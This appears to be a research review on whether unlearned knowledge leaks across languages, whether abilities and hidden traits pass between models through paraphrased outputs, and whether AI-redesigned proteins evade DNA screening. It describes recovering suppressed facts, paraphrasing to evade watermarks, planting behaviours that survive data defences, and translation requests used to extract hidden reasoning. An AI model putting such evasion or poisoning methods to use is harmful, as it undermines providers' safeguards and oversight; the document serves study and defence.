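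GradDiff's 110.5% is an average that mixes over-suppression with leakage. Removing 150% of the access in one language and 71% in another would give the same figure, although the first language is over-suppressed and the second still leaks. The last row, which shows the worst language, probably overstates the leaks somewhat. A language could qualify as the worst even if the taught model was only 0.05 above the reference, and at that level an error of 0.01 in the likelihood moves R by 20 percentage points. Choosing the worst of dozens of languages will pick up some of these errors.

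Unlearned knowledge also leaks in widely spoken languages. Of 70 models treated with RMU, 27 leaked most in Russian and 10 in English. One reason is that a fact can leak only in a language in which the model could access it before unlearning. Teaching a fact in one language raised the likelihood of the right answer by 0.82 in that language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both the question and the answer were.

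### Rewording within one language

Skow and colleagues also sorted rewordings of the English questions into 25 types, including the unchanged question. They had enough data to rank nine types by how often each gave the right answer a higher likelihood than a competing type did. After unlearning with SimNPO, questions with a changed modal verb (a word such as "can" or "might") ranked first in all three models and won 67.6% of their comparisons. They had won 77.7% before unlearning, so these questions were easier for the models from the start, and unlearning narrowed their lead. Questions with rearranged clauses won a few percentage points more after unlearning than before, which is better evidence of a gap in the unlearning, but the differences are modest.

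In a published example, a model still gave a supposedly forgotten name a likelihood of 0.827 after a direct request and 0.621 after a reordered question, so either wording would have exposed the failure. Shao and colleagues found that rewording had even less effect on written answers. They unlearned facts using one version of each question and tested three rewordings. Scores on the forgotten facts differed from those on the original version by between −3.7 and +1.6 percentage points. The gap reached 20.7 points for facts the model was supposed to keep, so a test that uses only the training questions can overstate how many of those facts it has retained.

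Changing the script has a much larger effect, as the Hindi example in the first section suggested. Skow and colleagues unlearned 16 models using questions in either Hindi script or Latin letters, then tested each model with both. The answers were always in Hindi script. When the test used the same script as the unlearning, the likelihood of the right answer fell by an extra factor of about 420 with SimNPO and about 3,900 with RMU. The runs all had the same fixed length and no stopping rule, so excessive unlearning may account for part of these factors, but much of the forgetting still depended on the script.

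Lizzo and Heck found a similar gap with UNLEARN. After they used it to remove facts from a Llama 3 model in English, the model passed the TOFU test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi written in Devanagari.

### Forgetting can be one-way

Unlearning in one language may affect another without the same happening in reverse. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen model about the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset in one of five languages, then used DPO to make it unlearn some of them in the same language or a different one. An entailment model scored the answers from 0 to 100. The table gives scores for questions in the language used to teach the model.

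| Taught in | Unlearned in | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93 | 3 |
| English | German | 93 | 76 |
| English | Chinese | 93 | 86 |
| German | English | 90 | 49 |
| Turkish | English | 99 | 44 |
| Russian | English | 95 | 85 |
| Chinese | English | 82 | 82 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that both script and language family matter, though script seems to matter more in these rows. The score fell by more than half in Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet like English but belongs to a different family. It fell by about a tenth in Russian, which is in the same family as English but uses a different alphabet.

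The Turkish result is also odd because the model trained in Turkish scored only 11 when asked about the authors in English, so there was little English knowledge to remove. But its score rose by 33 points when the researchers asked in English and told it to reply in Turkish. The model could retrieve the facts from English questions and had trouble only with answering in English. Unlearning in English could therefore block facts that the model was able to state only in Turkish.

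Other studies disagree about which languages are best to unlearn in. Farashah and colleagues taught an Aya model about the authors in ten languages. Unlearning in English left the Russian answers with 38% of their earlier probability, while unlearning in Russian left the English ones with 20%, so Russian was the better choice. In Shao and colleagues' tests with a version of gradient difference, English did far better than Bengali. On a scale where 1 is a perfect answer, unlearning in Bengali left a score of 0.519 in English, while unlearning in English left 0.009 in Bengali. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, also found that forgetting usually spreads better from English to other languages than the other way.

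No simple measure of distance between languages predicts these results well. Similarity of grammar was the best predictor that Farashah and colleagues tried, but its correlation of 0.35 to 0.40 accounts for only 12% to 16% of the variation.

Farashah and colleagues saw a more uniform effect when they trained the model in English to stop choosing national stereotypes in multiple-choice questions. Stereotyped answers fell in all ten languages. This may be because the training rewarded a general response, choosing "unknown", which can carry over between languages much as refusals do. Training a model to forget a single fact, such as which author won a prize, doesn't teach it a general response of this kind.

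### Why not unlearn in every language?

The obvious remedy is to translate the forget set into every language the model supports. Skow and colleagues tried this with nine models that had each learned the facts in six languages. The table compares unlearning in all six languages with unlearning in English alone and in the best set of three.

| Unlearned in | Forgotten facts fully revealed in answers | Gibberish answers | Loss of likelihood on retained facts |
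|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three languages | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six languages | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Unlearning in all six languages leaks least, but it produces more than five times as much gibberish as unlearning in English alone. The case against it is still weaker than Skow and colleagues suggest, because it did no more damage to retained facts than English-only unlearning, and using three languages already quadrupled the gibberish. The comparison also favors three languages because the researchers picked the best set after seeing the results, using damage to retained facts as one criterion.

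Unlearning in a single language can damage knowledge that was meant to be kept in other languages, and testing only in the first language can miss this. Shao and colleagues paired each fact to be forgotten with a similar one to be kept, such as facts about two hurricanes in the same season. After NPO, the score on the kept facts was 0.739 in the language of unlearning, almost unchanged from 0.763, but it fell to 0.391 in the other nine languages. The retain set was only in the language of unlearning, so training did not protect the same facts in the other languages.

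Shao and colleagues' main result is that forgetting across languages remains incomplete, and this is clearly true for some pairs, such as Bengali to English. But after NPO, the average score on forgotten facts in the other languages was 0.111, well below the 0.208 of the model that never learned them. Average scores fell below that reference for all six methods they tested. Much of what looks like forgetting in other languages is probably general damage, which a broad reading test can miss. In a second experiment, a model treated with gradient ascent scored 79% on such a test, compared with 81% before, while its score on the facts it was meant to keep fell from 0.827 to 0.078 in the language of unlearning.

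### COVER

Since some languages work better together than others, Skow and colleagues propose choosing them carefully. With a set of six languages that included Hausa, Nepali and Swahili, the worst choice of three left about twice as much access in the other three as the best choice. Picking the three languages that work best individually is unreliable, because their effects may overlap. The COVER method chooses a set without needing any translations of the forgotten facts:

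1. The software runs harmless sentences and their translations through the model and records the activations.
2. For each pair of languages, it measures how much more similar a sentence is to its own translation than to the closest unrelated sentence. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.6, the margin is 0.3.
3. For each possible set of three languages, it finds the best margin that each remaining language has with any member of the set.
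4. It ranks the sets by features such as the average and the lowest of these margins, with weights learned from earlier unlearning runs.

On new facts, COVER's choices reduced residual access in the remaining languages by 7.8% to 27.3% compared with the average set of three languages. In the best case, 28.5% of the access remained, down from about 39%. For Aya and Qwen, COVER made the same choices as a simpler version that averages the margins without any learning. For Llama, reusing the set that had worked best on an earlier request was about as good as COVER in one test and much better in the other, where it cut residual access by 11.3 points, compared with 3.8 for COVER.

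The gains were smaller on real news articles with human translations. COVER reduced residual access by 6.1% for Aya and 2.6% for Qwen when the prompt came from the start of an article, and by 2.0% and 0.9% when it came from the middle. The quality of the text the models were supposed to retain also fell.

Lizzo and Heck's experiments support unlearning in several languages. When they unlearned in every language but one, forgetting in the omitted language improved in every case compared with unlearning in only one language.

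### Why RMU looks strong in one study and weak in another

Jang and colleagues found RMU among the most robust methods, while in Skow and colleagues' tests it left the most unlearned knowledge accessible in other languages. The two results are compatible because the studies used RMU for different tasks.

The models in Skow and colleagues' study had recently learned the facts from a few passes over short texts, and RMU was then applied to the same material in one language. Models learn WMDP knowledge during pretraining, from many documents that word it differently, and RMU's forget set for it is a large body of papers. Such a large forget set may teach the model to scramble anything on the topic, however it is phrased. Lizzo and Heck warn that models may store invented facts differently from information learned in pretraining, so results on one may not hold for the other.

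The scoring also differs. A multiple-choice test records only which option gets the highest probability. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.10 to 0.24 while a wrong one stays at 0.30, the score doesn't change, but a likelihood measure registers the increase. The format also limits what translation can reveal. The answer to a WMDP question is a letter from A to D in any language, so translating the question resembles the condition in Skow and colleagues' results table where only the question changes. RMU removed 91.1% of the access in that condition, about as much as SimNPO. RMU's weakness appeared when the model had to produce the answer in another language, which a multiple-choice test doesn't require.

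The studies also differ in language coverage. Jang and colleagues used translation as one of several kinds of rewording, and Zephyr-7B is based on Mistral-7B, which Lizzo and Heck class as an English-only model. A model that reads a language poorly may answer a translated question wrongly even though it still has the knowledge. Finally, Jang and colleagues tested finished models, while Skow and colleagues stopped RMU as soon as it worked in one language. Longer training might have closed more of the gaps, but it would probably have damaged more of the models' other knowledge.

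Neither study varies these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. A useful next experiment would apply RMU to a strongly multilingual model and test its written answers about hazardous topics in languages such as Russian. Until then, RMU's good result on WMDP applies mainly to multiple-choice questions answered by models that work best in English.

### Suppression and removal

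Unlearning may remove a fact from a model or only stop the model from outputting it. To find out which, Xiang and colleagues compared their models' activations before and after unlearning. They found little change in the early and middle layers, where questions in different languages have similar representations. Most of the change was in the later layers, which turn a representation into words. This suggests that the model still retrieves the fact but doesn't output it.

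They tested this by trying to undo the change. They unlearned a different group of authors, calculated the average shift in activations that this caused, and subtracted it from the activations of the original unlearned model. The shift came from other authors, so it couldn't have supplied the missing facts, but subtracting it restored about half of the lost score in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, another open model. A shift calculated from English questions also worked in the other languages, though less evenly, and random shifts had a much smaller effect. The recovery figures are upper limits because the researchers used the forgotten facts to choose how much of the shift to subtract.

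Lizzo and Heck draw a similar distinction between behavioural forgetting, where a model fails a particular set of questions, and inaccessibility, where no method in a stated range can recover the information. They propose testing first with the original questions, then with rewordings and translations, and finally with deliberate attempts to recover the information.

| Test | If the knowledge appears | If it doesn't appear |
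|---|---|---|
| Reworded and translated questions | Ordinary users can reach it | Other wordings or languages may still work |
| Likelihood of the right answer | The model favours the answer even if it writes something else | This version of the question may not draw it out |
| Probe on the activations | The answer is present inside the model | A simple classifier may be unable to read it |
| Reversing the change in activations | The model kept the facts and suppressed them | The method may have suppressed them in another way |
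| Brief retraining on some of the forgotten facts | If the other forgotten facts return, the model still held them | Longer or different training may bring them back |

The last test needs a reference model that never learned the material, because retraining can also teach a model to guess better. For TOFU, researchers can retrain both models and see whether the unlearned one improves more. For WMDP they have no such reference, so they can't easily tell recovered knowledge from new learning.

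An unlearning method that passes one kind of test can still fail another. Choi and colleagues designed SAUL to keep its effect when someone slightly alters the model's weights, but they note that this doesn't by itself protect against clever prompts. Making ELM fail on WMDP required no access to the weights.

Whether unlearning removes knowledge or only suppresses it matters more when people can access the model's internals. If a company offers a model only through its own website, users can't change its activations or retrain it, so suppression may be enough if it works in every language the model can process. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with the necessary skill can do both, and only removal offers lasting protection.

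## Can a capability pass to another model through reworded outputs?

Yes, a model trained on another model's answers can acquire some of that model's abilities, even if it never repeats a sentence from the answers. Paraphrasing the answers before training weakens the trace that a watermark leaves in the new model, but in the main experiment it also removed much of the skill. Some behavioural traits have passed to the new model even when the whole training set was paraphrased. In 2026 Anthropic reported about 200 million exchanges in which rivals allegedly collected its models' answers. Its account records are good evidence of the collection, but they don't show how much the rivals' models gained from it.

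### How distillation moves an ability

In distillation, a "teacher" model answers many prompts, and a developer then trains a "student" model to make those answers more probable, token by token. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a legitimate and widely used method, since companies distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model, which several providers' terms forbid.

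Training changes the student's weights, which affect its answers to every later question. A student trained on thousands of library notices could write a good notice for a swimming pool without reusing any of the teacher's sentences. A copy detector would find nothing, because the student has learned how to write notices.

In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-7B, an early open model, on 200,000 questions and answers written by GLM-4-9B-chat. Llama-7B's score on MT-Bench, a test of written answers marked out of 10, rose from 2.64 to about 4.

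### The trace a watermark leaves in a student

A student model trained on a teacher's token-watermarked answers learns a little of the teacher's preference for green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect radioactivity, a term from earlier work on marked images.

The preference is usually far too weak to see in a single answer. Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step and the student picks a green token 50.5% of the time. The test score from the section on watermarks is then

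z = (0.505T − 0.5T) / √(0.25T) = 0.01√T.

For a 200-token answer, z is 0.14, which is indistinguishable from chance, but for a million tokens it is 10. The teacher's owner can collect that many tokens by asking the student more questions.

Sander and colleagues had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 marked instructions and answers. They then trained an older Llama model on mixtures of these and unmarked ones in various proportions. They made the test more sensitive by focusing on word sequences the student had probably seen in training. The table gives the smallest share of marked data, among those they tried, at which the p-value fell below one in 100,000. The p-value is the chance that a model never trained on the marked text would score at least as high.

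| What the teacher's owner can do with the student | Owner kept the answers the student trained on | Owner doesn't know which answers they were |
|---|---|---|
| Run its weights | 1% | 5% |
| Only ask it questions | 1% | 10% |

The test should leave out phrases that the student repeats from a watermarked prompt, because these contain green tokens whether or not the student trained on watermarked text. When Sander and colleagues counted the repeats, the test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for a model that they could only query and that had not trained on watermarked text. Leaving the repeats out raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such a model.

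The trace is also weaker when the student is tested in a language other than that of the marked text. After training on marked English text, the student's English output gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰, while its output in four other languages gave p-values from about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.008. A second round of training, on text written by people, raised the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, but the trace was still detectable.

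### Paraphrasing the training data first

A developer who wants a student model to learn the teacher's skill without picking up the trace could paraphrase the teacher's answers before training on them. Pan and colleagues tested this with the 2023 paraphraser DIPPER. The last column below, calculated from their MT-Bench scores, shows how much of the improvement over the original student remained when the training data was paraphrased.

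| Watermark | Preceding tokens in the seed | Tokens tested | p-value, original answers | p-value, paraphrased answers | Share of skill gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 33% |
| KGW | 1 | 30,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 56% |
| KGW | 2 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 43% |
| SynthID-Text | 0 | 3,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 | 42% |
| SynthID-Text | 1 | 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 | 26% |
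| SynthID-Text | 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 16% |

KGW with a short seed remained detectable after paraphrase. In the other rows the evidence weakened or disappeared, except in the last row, where there was none before paraphrase.

Pan and colleagues report that paraphrasing lowered the student's MT-Bench scores by 15% to 32%, but this understates the loss because it counts the 2.64 points the student had before any training. The student lost 44% to 84% of what it had gained from training. The loss was much smaller on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, where the student kept more than half of its gain in every case and usually over 70%.

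A newer paraphraser would probably do less damage than DIPPER. But a rewriter good enough to preserve everything in the teacher's answers may be nearly as capable as the teacher, and its owner would have less reason to copy the teacher. Pan and colleagues also tried two attacks tailored to the watermark. Both kept the p-value above 0.01 in every setting, and one of them changed the MT-Bench score by no more than 5%.

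Even without any attack, longer seeds leave a fainter trace. When the seed used three preceding tokens, as in the SynthID-Text configuration that Schäfer and colleagues tested, Pan and colleagues found no trace in a million tokens (p = 0.64). They prompted the student with ordinary web text, so the more targeted test of Sander and colleagues might find one. Still, a watermark with a seed that long seems a poor choice for catching distillation.

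Using several teachers weakens the trace too. When half of the training data came from a model marked with KGW and half from one marked with SynthID-Text, the p-value rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹ for KGW and from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003 for SynthID-Text. This is partly because each teacher supplied half as much text.

### Traits that survive paraphrase

Student models can also pick up traits from a teacher that nobody can see in the text. Cloud and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises and extends. Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then trained a copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers trained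 to misbehave also passed on their misbehaviour through numbers.

The effect is best established when teacher and student start as the same model. Gisler and colleagues tested this case with paraphrases instead of numbers. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a particular animal, and had it reword 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model discarded any paraphrase it scored at or below 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano then trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, and another copy trained on paraphrases by a teacher with no favourite animal. The table compares how often the two copies named the animal.

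| Animal the teacher loved | Difference after paraphrases of unrelated sentences | Difference after paraphrases of sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | – |

In the right-hand column, surprisingly, the student's preference for dolphins increased after training on thousands of faithful rewordings of hostile sentences, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. A second AI judge found that the teacher had softened the hostility in fewer than 0.5% of the sentences. But no human checked the rewordings, and the effect was large for only two of the five animals.

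Here the rewording added the trait to the text, so the experiment didn't test whether rewording can remove a trait that is already there. It does show that a model used to clean a dataset by paraphrasing it may add a trait of its own, at least when the student is a copy of that model.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to plant a chosen behaviour in a student model, then tested 11 defences applied to the training data. The behaviour survived all of them, including having another model paraphrase every sample. It also passed between different models much more reliably than in the original subliminal learning effect.

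One explanation is that their signal lies partly in meaning. Gisler and colleagues note that in an earlier study by Draganov's group, faint associations with the trait remained in the text after filtering. A faithful paraphrase would keep these associations, just as it keeps a watermark placed in the meaning of sentences. Paraphrasing should more easily remove a trait carried only by the teacher's choice of words.

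Two other papers propose mechanisms for this transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports passing a preference for tigers between copies of Llama 3.1 8B through paraphrased instructions and answers. It traces the effect to a single direction in the model's activations, much like the refusal direction described earlier. This may explain why a shared starting point helps, since two copies of a model represent things in the same directions and unrelated models may not. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. If that is right, training the whole model would carry less risk. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this for GPT-4.1 nano, because the company doesn't publish how its training service works.

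### Harmless answers that add up to a hazard

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training an open model on harmless-looking answers from a safeguarded model closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry ability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

Making an output filter more accurate can't prevent this because, unlike in a label flip, the filter correctly classifies each response as harmless. The hazard arises later, when somebody else trains a model on thousands of such responses, and the filter never examines that model. Glukhov and colleagues make a similar argument about harmless pieces, but in their case a person has to know how the pieces fit together, whereas in distillation the training combines them.

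The provider could refuse whole subjects, but then chemistry students and everyone else with an ordinary question on those subjects would get no answer. Otherwise it has to consider each response together with who is asking, how often, and for what kind of material.

### What the laboratories disclosed in 2026

That is how Anthropic says it found the campaigns it made public in February. It accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. A single prompt might look harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

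The figures grew quickly. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, Anthropic reported in September nearly 200 million exchanges across five campaigns. It attributed 151 million of them, made between May and July, to Alibaba. US agencies made their own accusations on 8 September. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agencies named six companies and Anthropic named seven laboratories, and that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

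OpenAI was more cautious about its own case. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes attempts since July to extract its models' protected reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its final answer. OpenAI calls the activity "consistent with" distillation, which leaves room for other explanations.

China's commerce ministry said the American officials' accusation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models, Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

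Others doubt that the word "theft" fits. Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or just learning if nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Breaking a provider's terms of service or opening fraudulent accounts could be unlawful even if distillation isn't theft. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the companies it accuses and, in its February statement, used the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

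### Rewording as a defence

A teacher model's reasoning is valuable for training a student model because it shows how the teacher reached an answer. As a defense, providers often show users a reworded summary instead of the full reasoning. Anthropic found that a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8% (许, 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). OpenAI found the same pattern in coding and defensive security (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

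How much the summaries withheld depends on how well the student model performed beforehand. If it had scored 60% before training (an invented figure), training on the summaries would still have given it 11.8 of the 20.4 points available. A summary good enough to help a user follow the reasoning probably also helps a student model.

Some attempts to get past this defence used translation. 许 reports that Anthropic's classifiers now block requests for Claude to translate its earlier reasoning, and that they wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the amount of harvested data fell by around 90 to 99% overall. O’Shei reports that the success rate of one kind of extraction in OpenAI's internal tests fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies measured their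 own defences, and a low success rate for known attacks doesn't predict the rate for new ones.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it, since it often shows the first sign that an autonomous system is going wrong.

### What would prove that an ability was copied?

Account records are the strongest public evidence so far, but they mainly prove that outputs were collected. Anthropic traced the February campaigns through network addresses, payment patterns and request details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's product plans, and saw nearly half of the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This makes training the likely purpose. Outsiders can't check the records, and there may be none if a laboratory buys conversations from a third party,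 which Martindale describes as hard to trace.

A watermark trace would be evidence from the student model itself, with a known rate of false alarms, but it could have an innocent explanation. People publish a lot of text written by chatbots, so a developer who trains on web pages will take in some marked text without contacting the provider. Marked text can also get in when workers hired to write training examples secretly use a chatbot, as Sander and colleagues mention.

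The two kinds of evidence are much stronger together. A provider that kept the answers it sent to suspicious accounts could test for those specific answers, which would then need to make up only 1% of the training data, as the first table in this section shows. A clear result for those answers and a weaker one for similar texts sent to other customers would be hard to explain by accidental exposure. This couldn't settle the largest case, the campaign attributed to Alibaba. That campaign ended in July, before Anthropic announced its watermark, so the answers probably carried no mark.

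Similar behaviour alone is the weakest evidence that one model was trained on another's outputs, because two models may solve problems the same way after learning from the same books and websites. Shared peculiarities would be stronger evidence, as they are with copied texts, but a student model trained on paraphrased answers may lose the teacher's habits of phrasing. A hidden trait of the kind Cloud and colleagues studied could survive paraphrasing. However, preferences for three of the five animals hardly passed to the student at all, and such traits pass mainly between models built on the same base model, which rival developers seldom share.

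None of these methods measures how much ability a student gained. Pan and colleagues could measure it because they had the student model as it was before the training and knew everything it was trained on afterwards. Only a competitor has both for its own model, so a provider would need the competitor's cooperation or a court order to make the same comparison.

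## Does the same problem arise when the text is a protein sequence?

The same problem arises with proteins, because two with quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes and do the same job. The software that DNA companies use to spot dangerous orders has mostly looked for similar sequences. In a study published in October 2025, researchers used AI to rewrite 72 harmful proteins on a computer, and existing screening tools missed many of the rewritten versions. After software updates, the tools caught an average of 97% of the versions that seemed more likely to work. In a laboratory test on harmless proteins, AI couldn't yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped screening.

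### Why DNA companies check their orders

A protein is a chain of about 300 amino acids on average, drawn from 20 kinds. Their order largely determines the shape the chain folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Cells store the order in DNA, where three letters encode each amino acid. A researcher who wants to study a protein can send its sequence to a company such as Twist Bioscience, which makes the DNA. The researcher then puts the DNA into cells, which make the protein.

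The same service could supply DNA for a toxin or part of a virus. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace the concern to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private developers had written screening software that companies could use voluntarily. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body founded in 2010, now has more than 40 members in 10 countries.

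Tessa Alexanian, who works on screening at the non-profit IBBIS, explained in an October 2025 Microsoft Research podcast why DNA companies are a good place for a check. A biological threat can't harm anyone until somebody physically makes it, so a dangerous design that gets past every earlier safeguard still has to get past the DNA company. Text has no equivalent stage, because a reader can use written instructions as soon as they appear.

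Companies check both the customer and the sequence. Nearly every alarm is false because real threats are extremely rare. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told Science News, in *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins.

The software checks a sequence by comparing it with a database of known toxins and disease-causing organisms. Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond sequence similarity*, say the usual rule is to flag an order if its best match is a listed sequence. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) explains that the software compares proteins as well as DNA, which deals with one simple kind of rewording. Most amino acids have several three-letter spellings in DNA, so many different stretches of DNA encode the same protein. Converting the DNA into amino acids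 before comparing removes that variation, much as STEAM translates a suspect text back before testing it for a watermark. This conversion doesn't help if the amino acids themselves have changed.

Checking for similarity can also raise false alarms. Changing a single amino acid in a critical place can stop a protein from working while leaving its sequence almost identical, like the library notice with "open" in place of "close". Abel and colleagues add that harmless genes from regulated organisms often get flagged.

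### The Paraphrase Project

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether openly available AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein in a way that kept its structure but escaped screening. Wittmann compares these tools to image generators, which can respond to a request for a cartoon of a dog playing fetch with a new picture that still shows a dog. A protein design tool can take a shape and propose a new sequence that should fold into it.

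The two researchers generated thousands of variants of the toxin ricin as computer files and asked two DNA companies to screen them with their software. Up to 100% went undetected, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes generating the variants as "akin to paraphrasing a sentence".

A larger team then repeated the test with about 76,000 variants of 72 proteins, including toxins and proteins that help viruses infect people. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) report in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that existing software could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences, though some tools detected them much better than others. The software flagged nearly all the originals, so the databases were adequate and the weakness was in how the software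 compared sequences against them.

The developers of the screening software wrote patches during the project. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the final detection rate as 97% on average across the tools, so a particular company's software may do better or worse. The figure covers only the variants that computer predictions rated more likely to work like the original. Leaving out the others makes sense, because a toxin that no longer works is harmless. But the 97% therefore depends on the accuracy of the predictions, and nobody made any of the variants to check the predictions.

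In a follow-up, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, gave four patched tools a harder task, which was to recognise redesigned proteins from short pieces of their genes. Two of the tools did this well without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved on the originals. To take account of false alarms as well as misses, the researchers scored each tool with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

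MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false alarms, and TN and FN are the numbers of sequences correctly and wrongly passed. A perfect tool scores 1. Suppose a tool screens 100 hazardous sequences and 100 harmless ones. If it gets 90 of each right, it scores 0.8. If it catches every hazardous sequence but also flags 90 harmless ones, it scores only 0.23. One of the four tools had this second problem before its upgrade, and another missed too many hazardous pieces.

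These results are reassuring about the patches, with two reservations. The researchers used only variants that at least three of the four tools had already flagged when given the whole sequence, so the test shows whether the tools still flag those variants with less information, but can't reveal new kinds of variant that they miss. The team also includes people from companies that make or use screening software. It made sense for them to take part, since nobody else could have fixed the tools, but an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

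### Does a rewritten protein still work?

The comparison with language is weakest on this question. Anyone who reads English can tell in a few seconds whether a paraphrase of the library notice still gives the closing time, but nobody can read a protein sequence this way. Software can predict the protein's shape, but only an experiment can show what it does.

Because researchers can't responsibly run that experiment on toxins, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used harmless proteins as stand-ins in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. The team, led from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had AI systems redesign the proteins, then applied the test by use from the first section by making the new versions and measuring whether they still worked.

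A redesigned protein could lose the original's activity even if its predicted structure was similar. Ikonomova and colleagues concluded that the systems weren't yet powerful enough to reliably rewrite a given protein while both keeping its activity and evading screening. They also found that testing the designs took a lot of time, skill and money. Unlike someone paraphrasing an essay, who knows at once whether it worked, a person redesigning a protein has to find out in the laboratory.

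The word "reliably" in that conclusion allows for occasional successes. The results come from a few harmless proteins, and a toxin might be easier or harder to rewrite. Still, they suggest that the computer study overstated the danger, since many of the variants that escaped detection would probably have done nothing.

| | Text | Protein |
|---|---|---|
| Surface form | Words and their order | Amino acids and their order |
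| Meaning | What a reader can do with it | What it does in a living thing |
| How to check a rewrite | Read it | Make it and test it |
| Effect of a small mistake | The reader can often guess what was meant | The protein may not work at all |
| Last chance to stop it | Before the reader sees it | Before someone makes the DNA |

Proteins are also much less tolerant of rewording than sentences. A chain of 300 amino acids has 20³⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁹⁰, and hardly any of them do anything useful. Abel and colleagues cite an estimate that even for a task as simple as sticking to one particular molecule, fewer than one sequence in 10¹¹ may work. The further a design moves from the natural protein, the harder it is for similarity screening to recognise, but the more likely it is to fail.

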